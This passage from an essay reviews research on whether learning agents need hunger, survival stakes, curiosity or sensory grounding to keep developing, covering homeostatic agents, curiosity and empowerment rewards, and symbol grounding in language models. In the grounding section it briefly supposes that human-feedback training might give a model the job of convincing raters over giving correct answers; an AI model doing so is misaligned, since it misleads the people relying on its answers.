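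The fuller journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long spoken of a person as having "multiple selves". Yoshida and colleagues cite it as evidence that separate learners are more efficient in complex environments. For the question of continued development, though, it matters that the team of learners in the 2022 experiment reached stable levels and then held them. The team quickly learned to do one job well, but the experiment never expanded that job.

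### A language model with an energy budget

*Metabolic Self-Organization* tests a survival condition without a physical body. Its small language model uses up a finite supply of energy as it writes, and its input can include readings of its internal state. The model lasted more than 31 steps with these readings and about 20 without them. When the experimenters took the readings away, it collapsed within 13 steps. It also lasted longer when random disturbances were correlated from one step to the next (20.5 steps) than when they were independent (8.6 steps).

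The preprint describes the outcome as the spontaneous emergence of a "functional self-boundary" and concludes that vulnerability can bring about agency. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is weak evidence for this, because the model could run out of energy in both conditions. The conditions differed in whether the model received information about its own state, and even a thermostat regulates better with such information. Feedback also led to what the preprint calls "constant frugality", which may keep a model running longer without giving it any new ability.

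### Survival without a reward

In *Artificial Id*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, Shkolnikov removed the reward altogether. The "id" is a proposed component that would determine whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, while a separate reasoning system, such as a language model, works out how to do it. The experiment tested only whether a very simple controller can come to behave usefully when nobody gives it a goal. It did not test the id combined with a reasoning system, or whether that combination is safe.

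A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish, where it can sense two nearby sources, one of which contains food. A weak force pushes it towards a rough estimate of where the food is, and a controller adds its own force to this push. In the worlds where sensing matters, the controller has only twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When that time runs out, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body, which keeps its position and speed. The controller gets no reward and cannot sense how long it has left.

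Shkolnikov ran each condition with 2,048 parallel lineages and repeated it with three random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in a simulation. Each run lasted 100 controller lifetimes. The main measure was occupancy, the share of time spent in the region near food over the last twenty lifetimes.

In the first world, the rough estimate was fairly accurate. Selection favoured an almost constant backward push, although Shkolnikov had expected controllers to learn to steer by their sensors. The push kept the body below the speed at which its heading changes, so the force always pointed in the same direction. Together with the guidance, this held the body just inside the food region. A controller that sensed nothing and applied a constant force did equally well, so the selected controllers had not learned to steer. A hand-built steering controller did better than both, but the almost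 constant push was easier for selection to reach.

Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so a constant push was no longer enough. In this second world, controllers came to steer by the direction of the food, and occupancy rose from 0.034 to at least 0.684 in every run. Removing the sensory inputs sharply reduced occupancy. In the third world, he changed the rules after fifty lifetimes. One change swapped left and right in the food sensor, so the learned steering led away from food. Another moved the food to the other source. He compared populations that could keep changing with populations he had frozen.

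| Situation | Occupancy of changing populations, three runs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Second world: guidance out of date | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 | Best constant push: 0.405. Hand-built steering: 0.674 |
| Third world: food sensor reversed | Above 0.405 in all three | Frozen populations: below 0.01 |
| Third world: food moved to the other source | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 | Frozen populations: 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 |

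After the sensor reversal, the typical controller's response to the food signal changed sign, which is direct evidence that new steering had replaced the old. Populations recovered less consistently when mutation size was fixed rather than free to evolve. At one fixed size, occupancy stayed near zero in all three runs, and at another it reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

These results show that useful behaviour can develop, and then change, without a reward for the behaviour itself. But no individual controller learned anything, and none had a survival drive in the sense of an internal signal that tracks its own functioning. The designer built a world in which controllers that stayed near food lasted longer and left more copies. Selection across the population then produced the behaviour, much as in Lehman and colleagues' "diversify-and-filter". Shkolnikov acknowledges that this selection still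 acts as a fitness criterion.

Even without a reward, the designer also shaped the result. When the first world produced the wrong behaviour, he redesigned the environment so that steering would be an advantage. The 2,048 lineages in a run share a world and a stream of random numbers, so Shkolnikov counts only the three runs as independent samples, which is too few to compare methods reliably. With twenty parameters, the agents also have little room to accumulate abilities.

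### When every need is met

An agent that can keep its variables in range has no further reason to learn. Ashby's cat beside its fire was an early example. In the formula, an agent at its set points has a drive of zero, the minimum, so the most total reward it can still earn is also zero, and it gets that by staying where it is. Researchers call a version of this difficulty the "dark room" problem, after an objection to theories that the brain tries to minimise surprise. If an animal wanted only that, it could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising ever happens. The objection applies here almost unchanged, because Keramati and Gutkin treat their drive as equivalent to surprise, meaning how improbable it is for a creature of that kind to be in that state.

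Hunger explains why an agent with a body keeps acting, but it doesn't explain why the agent would keep learning. The agent's internal variables decay, so it drifts away from its set points if it does nothing. Yet a routine that worked yesterday will usually satisfy today's hunger. In Dulberg and colleagues' experiment, the agent's needs ran down at every step throughout its life, and a stable routine was enough to meet them.

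Scarcity makes the routine harder to find. When food is scarce, an agent may have to learn to search more widely, store food or use less energy. A homeostatic agent can have a reason to do this before it is hungry, as the alcohol experiment shows, but only if it looks far enough ahead. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the best setting for their single network. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, while a store at its set point takes 1,250 steps to run out, so the agent would not prepare for a distant famine. An agent that did look far enough ahead would still have a reason to stop improving once it could survive the worst shortage it expected, and too severe a shortage would kill it.

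The more promising reply is that the world keeps changing. An article on Robohub points out that nature supplies plenty of novelty unsought, and that the hard part is keeping one's body and home in order despite it. On this view, agents sit still in dark rooms only because experimenters give them worlds that change too little. Shkolnikov's third world supports part of this reply, since populations that kept changing recovered after the reversal and frozen ones did not. But they recovered by replacing one way of steering with another, and had no more abilities afterwards than before. Other changes, such as in motor strength or food size, often required no new learning. Yoshida (2025) also used a changing world, a "bandit" task in which an agent must work out which of several options currently gives the most reward. An agent can get better at tracking the best option, but the set of options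 stays the same.

A changing world would produce continued development only if the changes kept demanding abilities that the agent lacks. If engineers devise those changes, they are still supplying the tasks. Weather, wear and other learning agents might produce the changes instead, but nothing guarantees that each challenge will be both new and within the agent's reach. Engineers could also give the agent a second motive, such as curiosity, that still operates when the agent is well fed. Yoshida and colleagues regard curiosity and homeostatic drives as complementary, and suggest using curiosity to improve exploration in homeostatic agents.

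Some researchers think that homeostasis could be enough without such help. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses it as a possible open-ended objective and outlines a hypothetical architecture. The preprint *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* goes further, claiming that an agent can continually acquire behaviours from bodily information and motivation alone. To support that claim, an experiment would have to show an agent acquiring new abilities long after it can meet its needs, without anyone making its world harder. None of the results from Yoshida's feeding robot, Dulberg and colleagues' agents, the language model or Shkolnikov's populations shows this. The agents learned to regulate themselves, and some adapted when conditions changed, but their abilities did not keep growing.

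## Can curiosity do the work that hunger is said to do?

Once an agent's needs are all met, a homeostatic reward gives it nothing more to gain, but it may still have plenty to learn. An intrinsic reward could motivate it to keep learning. Researchers have based such rewards on surprise, improvement and having options, and agents behave quite differently depending on which is used.

### Rewarding surprise

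The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. A model predicts what the agent will sense after each action, and the agent's reward is the size of the model's error. The model learns from the same experience, so the reward shrinks in familiar places and pushes the agent towards unfamiliar ones.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games. The game score played no part in training, and the agents got no signal when a game ended. With the better of two ways of encoding the screen, curious agents still outscored randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games.

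The agents also learned to avoid dying. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during play. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict, so dying shows it little that is new. But dying in Breakout only restarts the game, whereas a real fall could permanently damage an agent with a body.

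Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games partly because designers arrange games so that players who make progress keep meeting new things. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

The reward also fails when the agent cannot reduce its prediction error. In one maze, researchers included a television that the agent could control, and found that an agent can reward itself by using the television without making any progress. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that if the screen shows random images, each one is as unpredictable as the last, so the prediction error stays high however long the agent watches, and the agent learns nothing useful. This is the "noisy television" problem. A physical robot can have the same problem without a television. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer,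 Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) warns that a robot might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

### Rewarding improvement

Learning progress avoids this problem by rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Suppose the cleaning robot has tried three activities and measured its prediction error before and after practicing each.

| Activity | Earlier error | Latest error | Progress |
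|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Watching television static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rolling cans across the floor | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error chooses the static, where its latest error is highest, while a robot rewarded for progress in predicting chooses the cans. Once the second robot can predict how cans roll, it stops making progress there and has a reason to try something else. It also has a reason to leave a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn.

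A drop in error doesn't always mean that the robot has learned. If it turns from the static to the wall, its error drops from 0.9 to 0.1 even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had their system group experiences by similar situations, split the groups as experience accumulated, and measure progress separately within each group.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-television problem and this remedy to work that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared two of his methods, apparently the error reward and the progress reward, on a grid where half the cells showed learnable patterns of 200 pixels and the other half showed new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the mean error on the learnable cells was 7.11 with the first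 method and 2.94 with the second. Guessing 0.5 for every on-or-off pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, so the first agent's model had learned essentially nothing about the learnable patterns.

### A robot on a play mat

In their "playground experiment", Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could see, bite or bash. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite. It controlled these movements by setting five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the bash. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. At the start, the robot had no information about how its movements affected its sensor readings, and nobody rewarded it for biting or bashing anything.

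In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot began with random movements and then went through these stages:

1. It stopped biting and bashing, and just moved its head around.
2. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
3. It bashed without looking towards any particular object.
4. It looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy entered and left its view.
5. It turned to the toy that it could bite, and often managed to bite it.
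6. It turned to the toy that it could bash, and often managed to set it swinging.

Each run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers trained a model of the set-up on the robot's data and ran 200 simulated experiments. The simulated robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in all of them and of repeated successful bashing in 78%. In 34%, it went through the full sequence of looking, then biting and bashing aimlessly, then doing each with the right toy.

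The playground experiment had no comparison group, so the comparison comes from a separate, simpler simulation in which a robot moved and made sounds near a toy. The pitch of the sound determined whether the distance to the toy was trivial to predict, learnable with practice, or unlearnable. The progress-driven robot mastered the learnable case about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random, and finished with slightly lower error (about 0.090 against 0.096 in a typical run). A third robot, which always chose the action with the largest expected error, spent much of its time in situations where it could learn nothing useful.

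This is good evidence that curiosity can lead an agent to learn simple things before complex ones without a teacher or a need to survive, but weak evidence that it can keep the agent developing. Oudeyer and colleagues chose the three movements, the sensors and the toys. The toys returned to their resting state before each new action, so the robot could never build on what it had just done. Once it had learned what biting and bashing do, it had little else to discover.

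### Agents that choose their own goals

Later work applies learning progress to goals as well as to predictions. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used it to let a small language model, with 248 million parameters, decide what to practise in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The goals build on one another. The agent can pick things up, grow plants with water, use plants to grow herbivores, and use herbivores to grow carnivores. Growing a lion is impossible in a scene without water, and the agent has to find this out for itself. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and only about one in a thousand involved carnivores.

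Repeatedly testing the agent on every goal would take too long, so MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success. Because it predicts from the wording of the goal and the scene, practising one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. A goal's score is the size of the change in its predicted chance of success, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 both score 0.3. Falls count because the agent may be forgetting something it should practise again. The agent picks goals in proportion to their scores, with some random picks so that it keeps trying neglected ones.

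After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN's agents succeeded at least 90% of the time in all four categories. No other method did this without expert help, and agents that tracked each goal separately never mastered carnivores. A method that used groups of goals made by experts learned faster, largely because the experts put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could quickly discard. On goals not seen in training, MAGELLAN's estimate of the agent's success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that tracked goals separately and 0.09 for the one with expert groups.

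The agent had no body, energy budget or reward for surviving, so none of these is necessary for an agent to direct its own practice. But it chose its goals from a list the researchers had written, and it relied on their program to determine whether it had succeeded. The researchers also supplied the new goals when they replaced the whole list to test how the agent coped with change. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

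### Rewarding options

Empowerment measures what an agent can do, whether or not it has anything left to learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it as

E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's next action, or its next several actions, and S is what its sensors read afterwards. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the sensor reading reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could divide its choices among its possible actions, so empowerment describes the agent's situation and not its habits.

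An agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell in any of four directions. Its actions have no random effects, and it can sense its position. On open floor, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three possible cells and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a terminal state, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent whose sensors have failed also has zero empowerment, because empowerment covers both an agent's control over the world and its ability to sense that control (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). Television static that the agent can't influence doesn't increase its empowerment.

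An agent that seeks empowerment therefore avoids death without any reward for surviving, because terminal states have the lowest possible value. If it looks ten steps ahead, it also has a reason to recharge, since a robot with three steps of charge can reach fewer places than one with a full battery. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment partly as a signal that might help animals survive where death provides too little feedback for evolution.

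An agent that seeks empowerment must know in advance where its actions lead. A robot that has never seen anything fall might mistake a lift shaft for more floor and enter it, just as a homeostatic agent might. Empowerment also rewards the robot for having options, not for using them. The robot would gain options by learning to open doors, but once it has all the options it can find, it can stay in the middle of the room indefinitely.

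The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, put forward, rewards an agent for actually varying what it does. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* writes the value of a state as the expected sum, over all future steps *t*, of

γᵗ [αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

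The first H, or entropy, measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weights α and β set how much each counts. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses evenly among five actions forever has a value of about 23.2 bits. If the agent dies after ten steps, the value is only about 15.1 bits. It may therefore do best to act less freely for a while to find food. On this view, the agent seeks food so that it can keep moving, whereas the more traditional view is that curiosity evolved as a way to obtain things like food.

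Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that simulated agents following the principle produced something like dancing, hide-and-seek and a basic form of altruism. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that such agents avoid terminal states, where no further variety is possible. But if β is positive, random television images raise the score, so the noisy-television problem returns. Neither term measures learning, so an agent that has mastered ten movements could keep combining them forever without learning an eleventh.

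### Does curiosity need hunger behind it?

The evidence is against the idea that each animal learns to explore because exploring has led to food. This undercuts one version of a reply that defenders of the stakes claim can make, that animals explore only because it helps them meet their needs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), point out that under some conditions hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it is useful. A learned link to food would also fade unless it were renewed, but exploration stays rewarding without such renewal.

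Singh and colleagues conclude that animals evolved to be curious, probably because exploring helped them reproduce. Curiosity may well have evolved because it helped animals survive, but an animal can be curious without being hungry or expecting to be, so an engineer can build an agent that has curiosity but no hunger.

A harder objection is that curiosity gives an agent no way to tell which learnable things matter. The cleaning robot might make equal progress at predicting ripples in its bucket and predicting which floors are slippery, and it would earn the same progress reward for both. Empowerment has a similar weakness. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that lives in the dark but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash has any use.

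In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished an agent's reward, the signal it learned from during its life, from its fitness, a score for its whole life such as the amount of food it ate. They then searched thousands of possible reward functions for those whose agents achieved the highest fitness.

In one experiment, food appeared only in closed boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so it could not gain fitness during that time. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still gave a higher reward for opening a box (−0.01) than for the usual state of being hungry (−0.05). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for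 eating still had to learn at that point that boxes contained food.

In the later paper, an agent searched three corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers tested different combinations of a reward for eating and a reward for actions the agent had not tried recently.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
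|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for food did worst because its model of the world predicted worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. Adding curiosity prevented this, even though the model was still wrong. How much curiosity helped depends on that flaw, and Singh and colleagues regard compensating for an agent's limitations as a major function of intrinsic rewards.

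These results count against hunger as the only driver of learning, but they also support the objection to pure curiosity. The best reward still gave some weight to eating, since otherwise the agent would have eaten only by accident, when it stood on a worm. Curiosity helped because the search had selected it by how many worms the agent ate, so the measure of success had to come from outside curiosity.

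The score used to select reward functions need not measure survival. The agents in these experiments could not starve, and if the researchers had counted cans collected instead of worms eaten, the same kind of search might have favoured curiosity about cans. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to nature by removing the central score. Its agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and each agent's age and energy level determine when it reproduces or dies. The researchers expected this to select rewards that help the population grow. Even in this setup, an individual could inherit a reward for exploring with no reward for staying alive.

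Whether curiosity is enough depends on what we want from the agent. A robot that keeps becoming more expert on ripples is still developing, and it doesn't need hunger to do so. But if its abilities have to be useful, it also needs a standard of usefulness, such as hunger or a hospital's infection figures.

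## Do an agent's representations need sensory experience behind them?

Hunger and curiosity each give an agent a reason to learn. The grounding claim, which is about a different problem, is that an agent's words come to stand for actual things through its senses.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. If "stairs" is defined as "a series of steps" and "step" as "one level of a flight of stairs", the learner can't tell what either word means. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions* (2008) concludes that the learner must get the meanings of at least some words in another way. Once the learner knows enough words, definitions can supply the rest. According to *Hidden Structure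 and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), those first meanings probably come from direct experience of sensing and moving.

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A person may find the output meaningful, but Harnad argued that this meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). To solve this problem, he proposed tying some of the symbols to stored sensory patterns and to the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that other researchers soon raised the same problem for representations that aren't symbols.

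Large language models, the main case today, learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. They represent each word or piece as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model trained only on text faces a version of Harnad's problem, because it gets all these numbers from text.

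### Three questions in one word

People use "grounding" for at least three different questions. The first is about reference. When the coding agent writes "stairs", does the word stand for actual stairs, or does only the reader make that connection? The second is about human-likeness. Does the agent's concept of stairs resemble a person's, which includes tired legs and the fear of falling? The third is about practical competence. What can the agent do with the concept, such as work out whether someone in a wheelchair could reach the second floor?

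Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. Most people can refer to enriched uranium without being able to do anything with it. An engineer from a species that flies might design excellent stairs even if its concept of stairs were quite unlike ours.

### Why text might not be enough

The best-known argument is a thought experiment that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean something only to the castaways.

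Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models already gave plausible answers to such questions in 2023. Their reply counts against the prediction about competence, but someone could accept it and still deny that the octopus's signals refer to coconuts.

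The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued in 2023 that word meaning must be based on perception and action in both people and machines. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that a language model has only "skin-deep" common sense because it has no stable body or lasting world.

### Thinking without any senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) answers these critics by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything, including its own body. It might judge that one plus one is two and then prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers finds no contradiction in this, so he considers such a being possible unless someone can show that all thinking has a hidden feature that depends on the senses.

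One of several candidates he considers for that feature is the theory that every concept is partly made of sensory material. He thinks the evidence supports a weaker theory, that some concepts are. Seeing red is plausibly part of a person's concept of red, but the concept of two doesn't seem to have a sensory part. He calls his arguments far from conclusive, and a critic could still say that people only think they can imagine a pure thinker.

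A pure thinker could not fully grasp what "red", "painful" or "dancing" means, and it could not think about *that* cup, as someone looking at it can. If it could read and write, it could learn about water or Barack Obama from other people, though it still wouldn't have the full concept of red. Its words for water and Obama would refer to them by way of the people it learned those words from.

Chalmers concedes that a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. Humans may therefore need senses to develop thought, even if thinking itself doesn't require them. This matters for continued development because his hypothetical pure thinker, which has no senses, starts out with its concepts, so the argument doesn't explain how a machine would acquire them.

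### Borrowing the connection from people

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a model trained on text could get a connection to the world. They point out that a camera doesn't automatically provide one, because it gives the agent more numbers, and something still has to make those numbers represent objects such as stairs.

They draw on two conditions that philosophers commonly use to explain how an internal state can represent something. One is a causal link that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. That isn't enough, since smoke doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. The other is a history of selection or learning that gives the state a job. Some cells in the visual part of the brain have the job of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

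Language models have the causal link indirectly. People see and handle things and then write about them, and the models learn from the writing. Most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

The history is harder to supply, because predicting the next word is a job that concerns only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better candidate in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce answers that would rank higher. They argue that this training gives the model the job of saying true things about the world, so a false answer is a failure at that job. If they are right, a model trained only on text can refer to things in the world without having a camera or a body.

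One weakness of the comparison with uranium is that someone who learns about uranium from a book already understands words such as "heavy" and "metal", and learned some of them by lifting and touching things. Harnad's dictionary argument allows for this, because a learner who already understands enough words can get the rest from definitions. A language model has no such starting vocabulary, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument works only if the chain of causes is enough by itself, even for a learner that has never sensed anything. Human feedback raises another difficulty, because raters reward what they believe, and the model's function might therefore be to convince them rather than to give correct answers.

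Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from reference if reference is not evidence of understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim to have shown that models understand. The same question applies to continued development, because even if the coding agent's word "stairs" refers to stairs, that doesn't show what the agent could learn about them.

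### How closely do models match human concepts?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured human-likeness more directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on dimensions such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. Xu and colleagues used seven of these dimensions and called them non-sensorimotor. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience words through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, raters judged how much they experience "flower" by smelling or by using their torso.

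The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. The researchers changed the Lancaster questions to ask how much "human beings" experience each word, because the models kept responding that they had no body. The models were therefore predicting people's ratings, while the Lancaster participants had rated their own experience.

Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with individual people as much as those people agreed with one another. They counted the model as matching people if they found no reliable evidence that it agreed less.

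| Model | Training material | Non-sensorimotor matches | Sensory matches | Motor matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The method probably doesn't explain the drop from 16 of 28 to 2 of 20. The researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare on the sensory and motor questions, which should have made a difference harder to detect and a match easier to get. The pattern also stayed much the same after controlling for how concrete the words were.

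Another test compared which words the models and people treated as similar. For example, people rate "pasta" as closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. The two GPT models matched people only slightly less well on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but much less well on the motor dimensions. The Google models did much worse on both the sensory and motor dimensions.

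The reason the motor ratings were so poor is less clear. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in writing, or that motor concepts may depend more on having a body. More text about movement might solve the first problem but would not solve the second.

They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with about 26% for Gemini and PaLM. This fits the idea that training on images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways that their makers haven't fully disclosed. The researchers add that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may therefore not be the main reason for GPT-4's results.

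All four models are old (the GPT ratings date from May and June 2023), so the results can't show where current models fall short.

### What newer models say when nobody prompts them

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice", which name things nobody can see or touch. According to grounded theories of meaning, people understand such words through related experiences. "Art", for example, might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

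In one experiment, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social matters, and word associations. They then compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each word. The best model had a correlation of about 0.37 with people, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the figures were about 0.33 and 0.91.

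The models gave too many word associations and too few emotions and internal states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. The human figure is a demanding standard, though, because it comes from comparing the pooled answers of two groups, and a single person would probably fall short of it too.

The models came closer to people when asked directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and movement. The best correlation with human ratings was about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better on this test. The models could evidently use much of the relevant information when asked about it, but rarely brought it up themselves. This difference from people is real, but it may lie more in how models answer open questions than in what they can learn.

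### How a word becomes linked to a scene

Comparing ratings doesn't reveal how a model connects a word to anything. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues trained small models from scratch and observed the connection forming.

Their first data set consisted of conversations with young children and written descriptions of what was happening. The researchers gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the description and one for speech, so nothing in the codes linked "book" in a description to "book" in the conversation. A model had to learn that link while predicting the next word.

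To test it, they gave a model a description such as "child asked for a new book" and the start of a remark, "I love this". They then replaced the book in the scene with a toy and compared the probability that the model gave to the spoken word "book". The measure was

G = average of log [P(word | matching scene) / P(word | different scene)]

If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.08 in the matching scene and 0.02 in the other, the ratio is 4 and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.39. A model whose predictions don't depend on the scene scores zero.

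G rose during training in transformers (the design behind most language models) and in Mamba-2, a newer design. At first, G was highest for words that often appeared in both the descriptions and the speech. That relationship later weakened while G kept rising, so the models had learned more than which words tend to occur together. The LSTM, an older design, learned how often the words occurred together but barely used the scene.

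The researchers traced the link in a 12-layer transformer to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. Disabling these heads raised the model's average surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the correct word a lower probability, from 4.77 to 5.62. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. This is good evidence that those heads are partly responsible for the link.

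But in this experiment both sides of the link are text. Wu and colleagues accept that it could count as binding one symbol to another, as in Harnad's dictionary. They therefore repeated the test with photographs and found a smaller effect of the same kind. No one had told the model which part of a picture went with which word, and it had no reward for surviving. So once an agent has a sensory channel, ordinary prediction can connect words to it. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent needs the channel.

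### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen colour still learn a lot about it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or with very limited vision represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Language is the obvious source, since nobody can feel or hear a banana's colour.

Language models show something similar. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names paired with the numbers that computers use to mix those colours. It could then produce suitable numbers for other colour names, whose numbers it had not been given. They warn that this doesn't prove the model's colour words refer to colours, because it is easy to find some correspondence between any two structured sets. Still, the skill is useful, and GPT-3 has it without ever having received an image.

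Blind people's understanding of colour shows that an agent can learn about what a sense detects without having that sense. It is weaker evidence about agents with no senses at all, because blind people can touch, hear and move, which gives them many grounded words from which to build that understanding. Chalmers would add that someone who has never seen red still lacks part of the concept.

### When would missing senses stop an agent learning?

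Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether a model could keep learning. They compared models that had already been trained with people, and a difference from people doesn't by itself show that a model's learning is limited. The coding agent could misjudge how much people use their torsos to experience a flower and still keep getting better at writing software.

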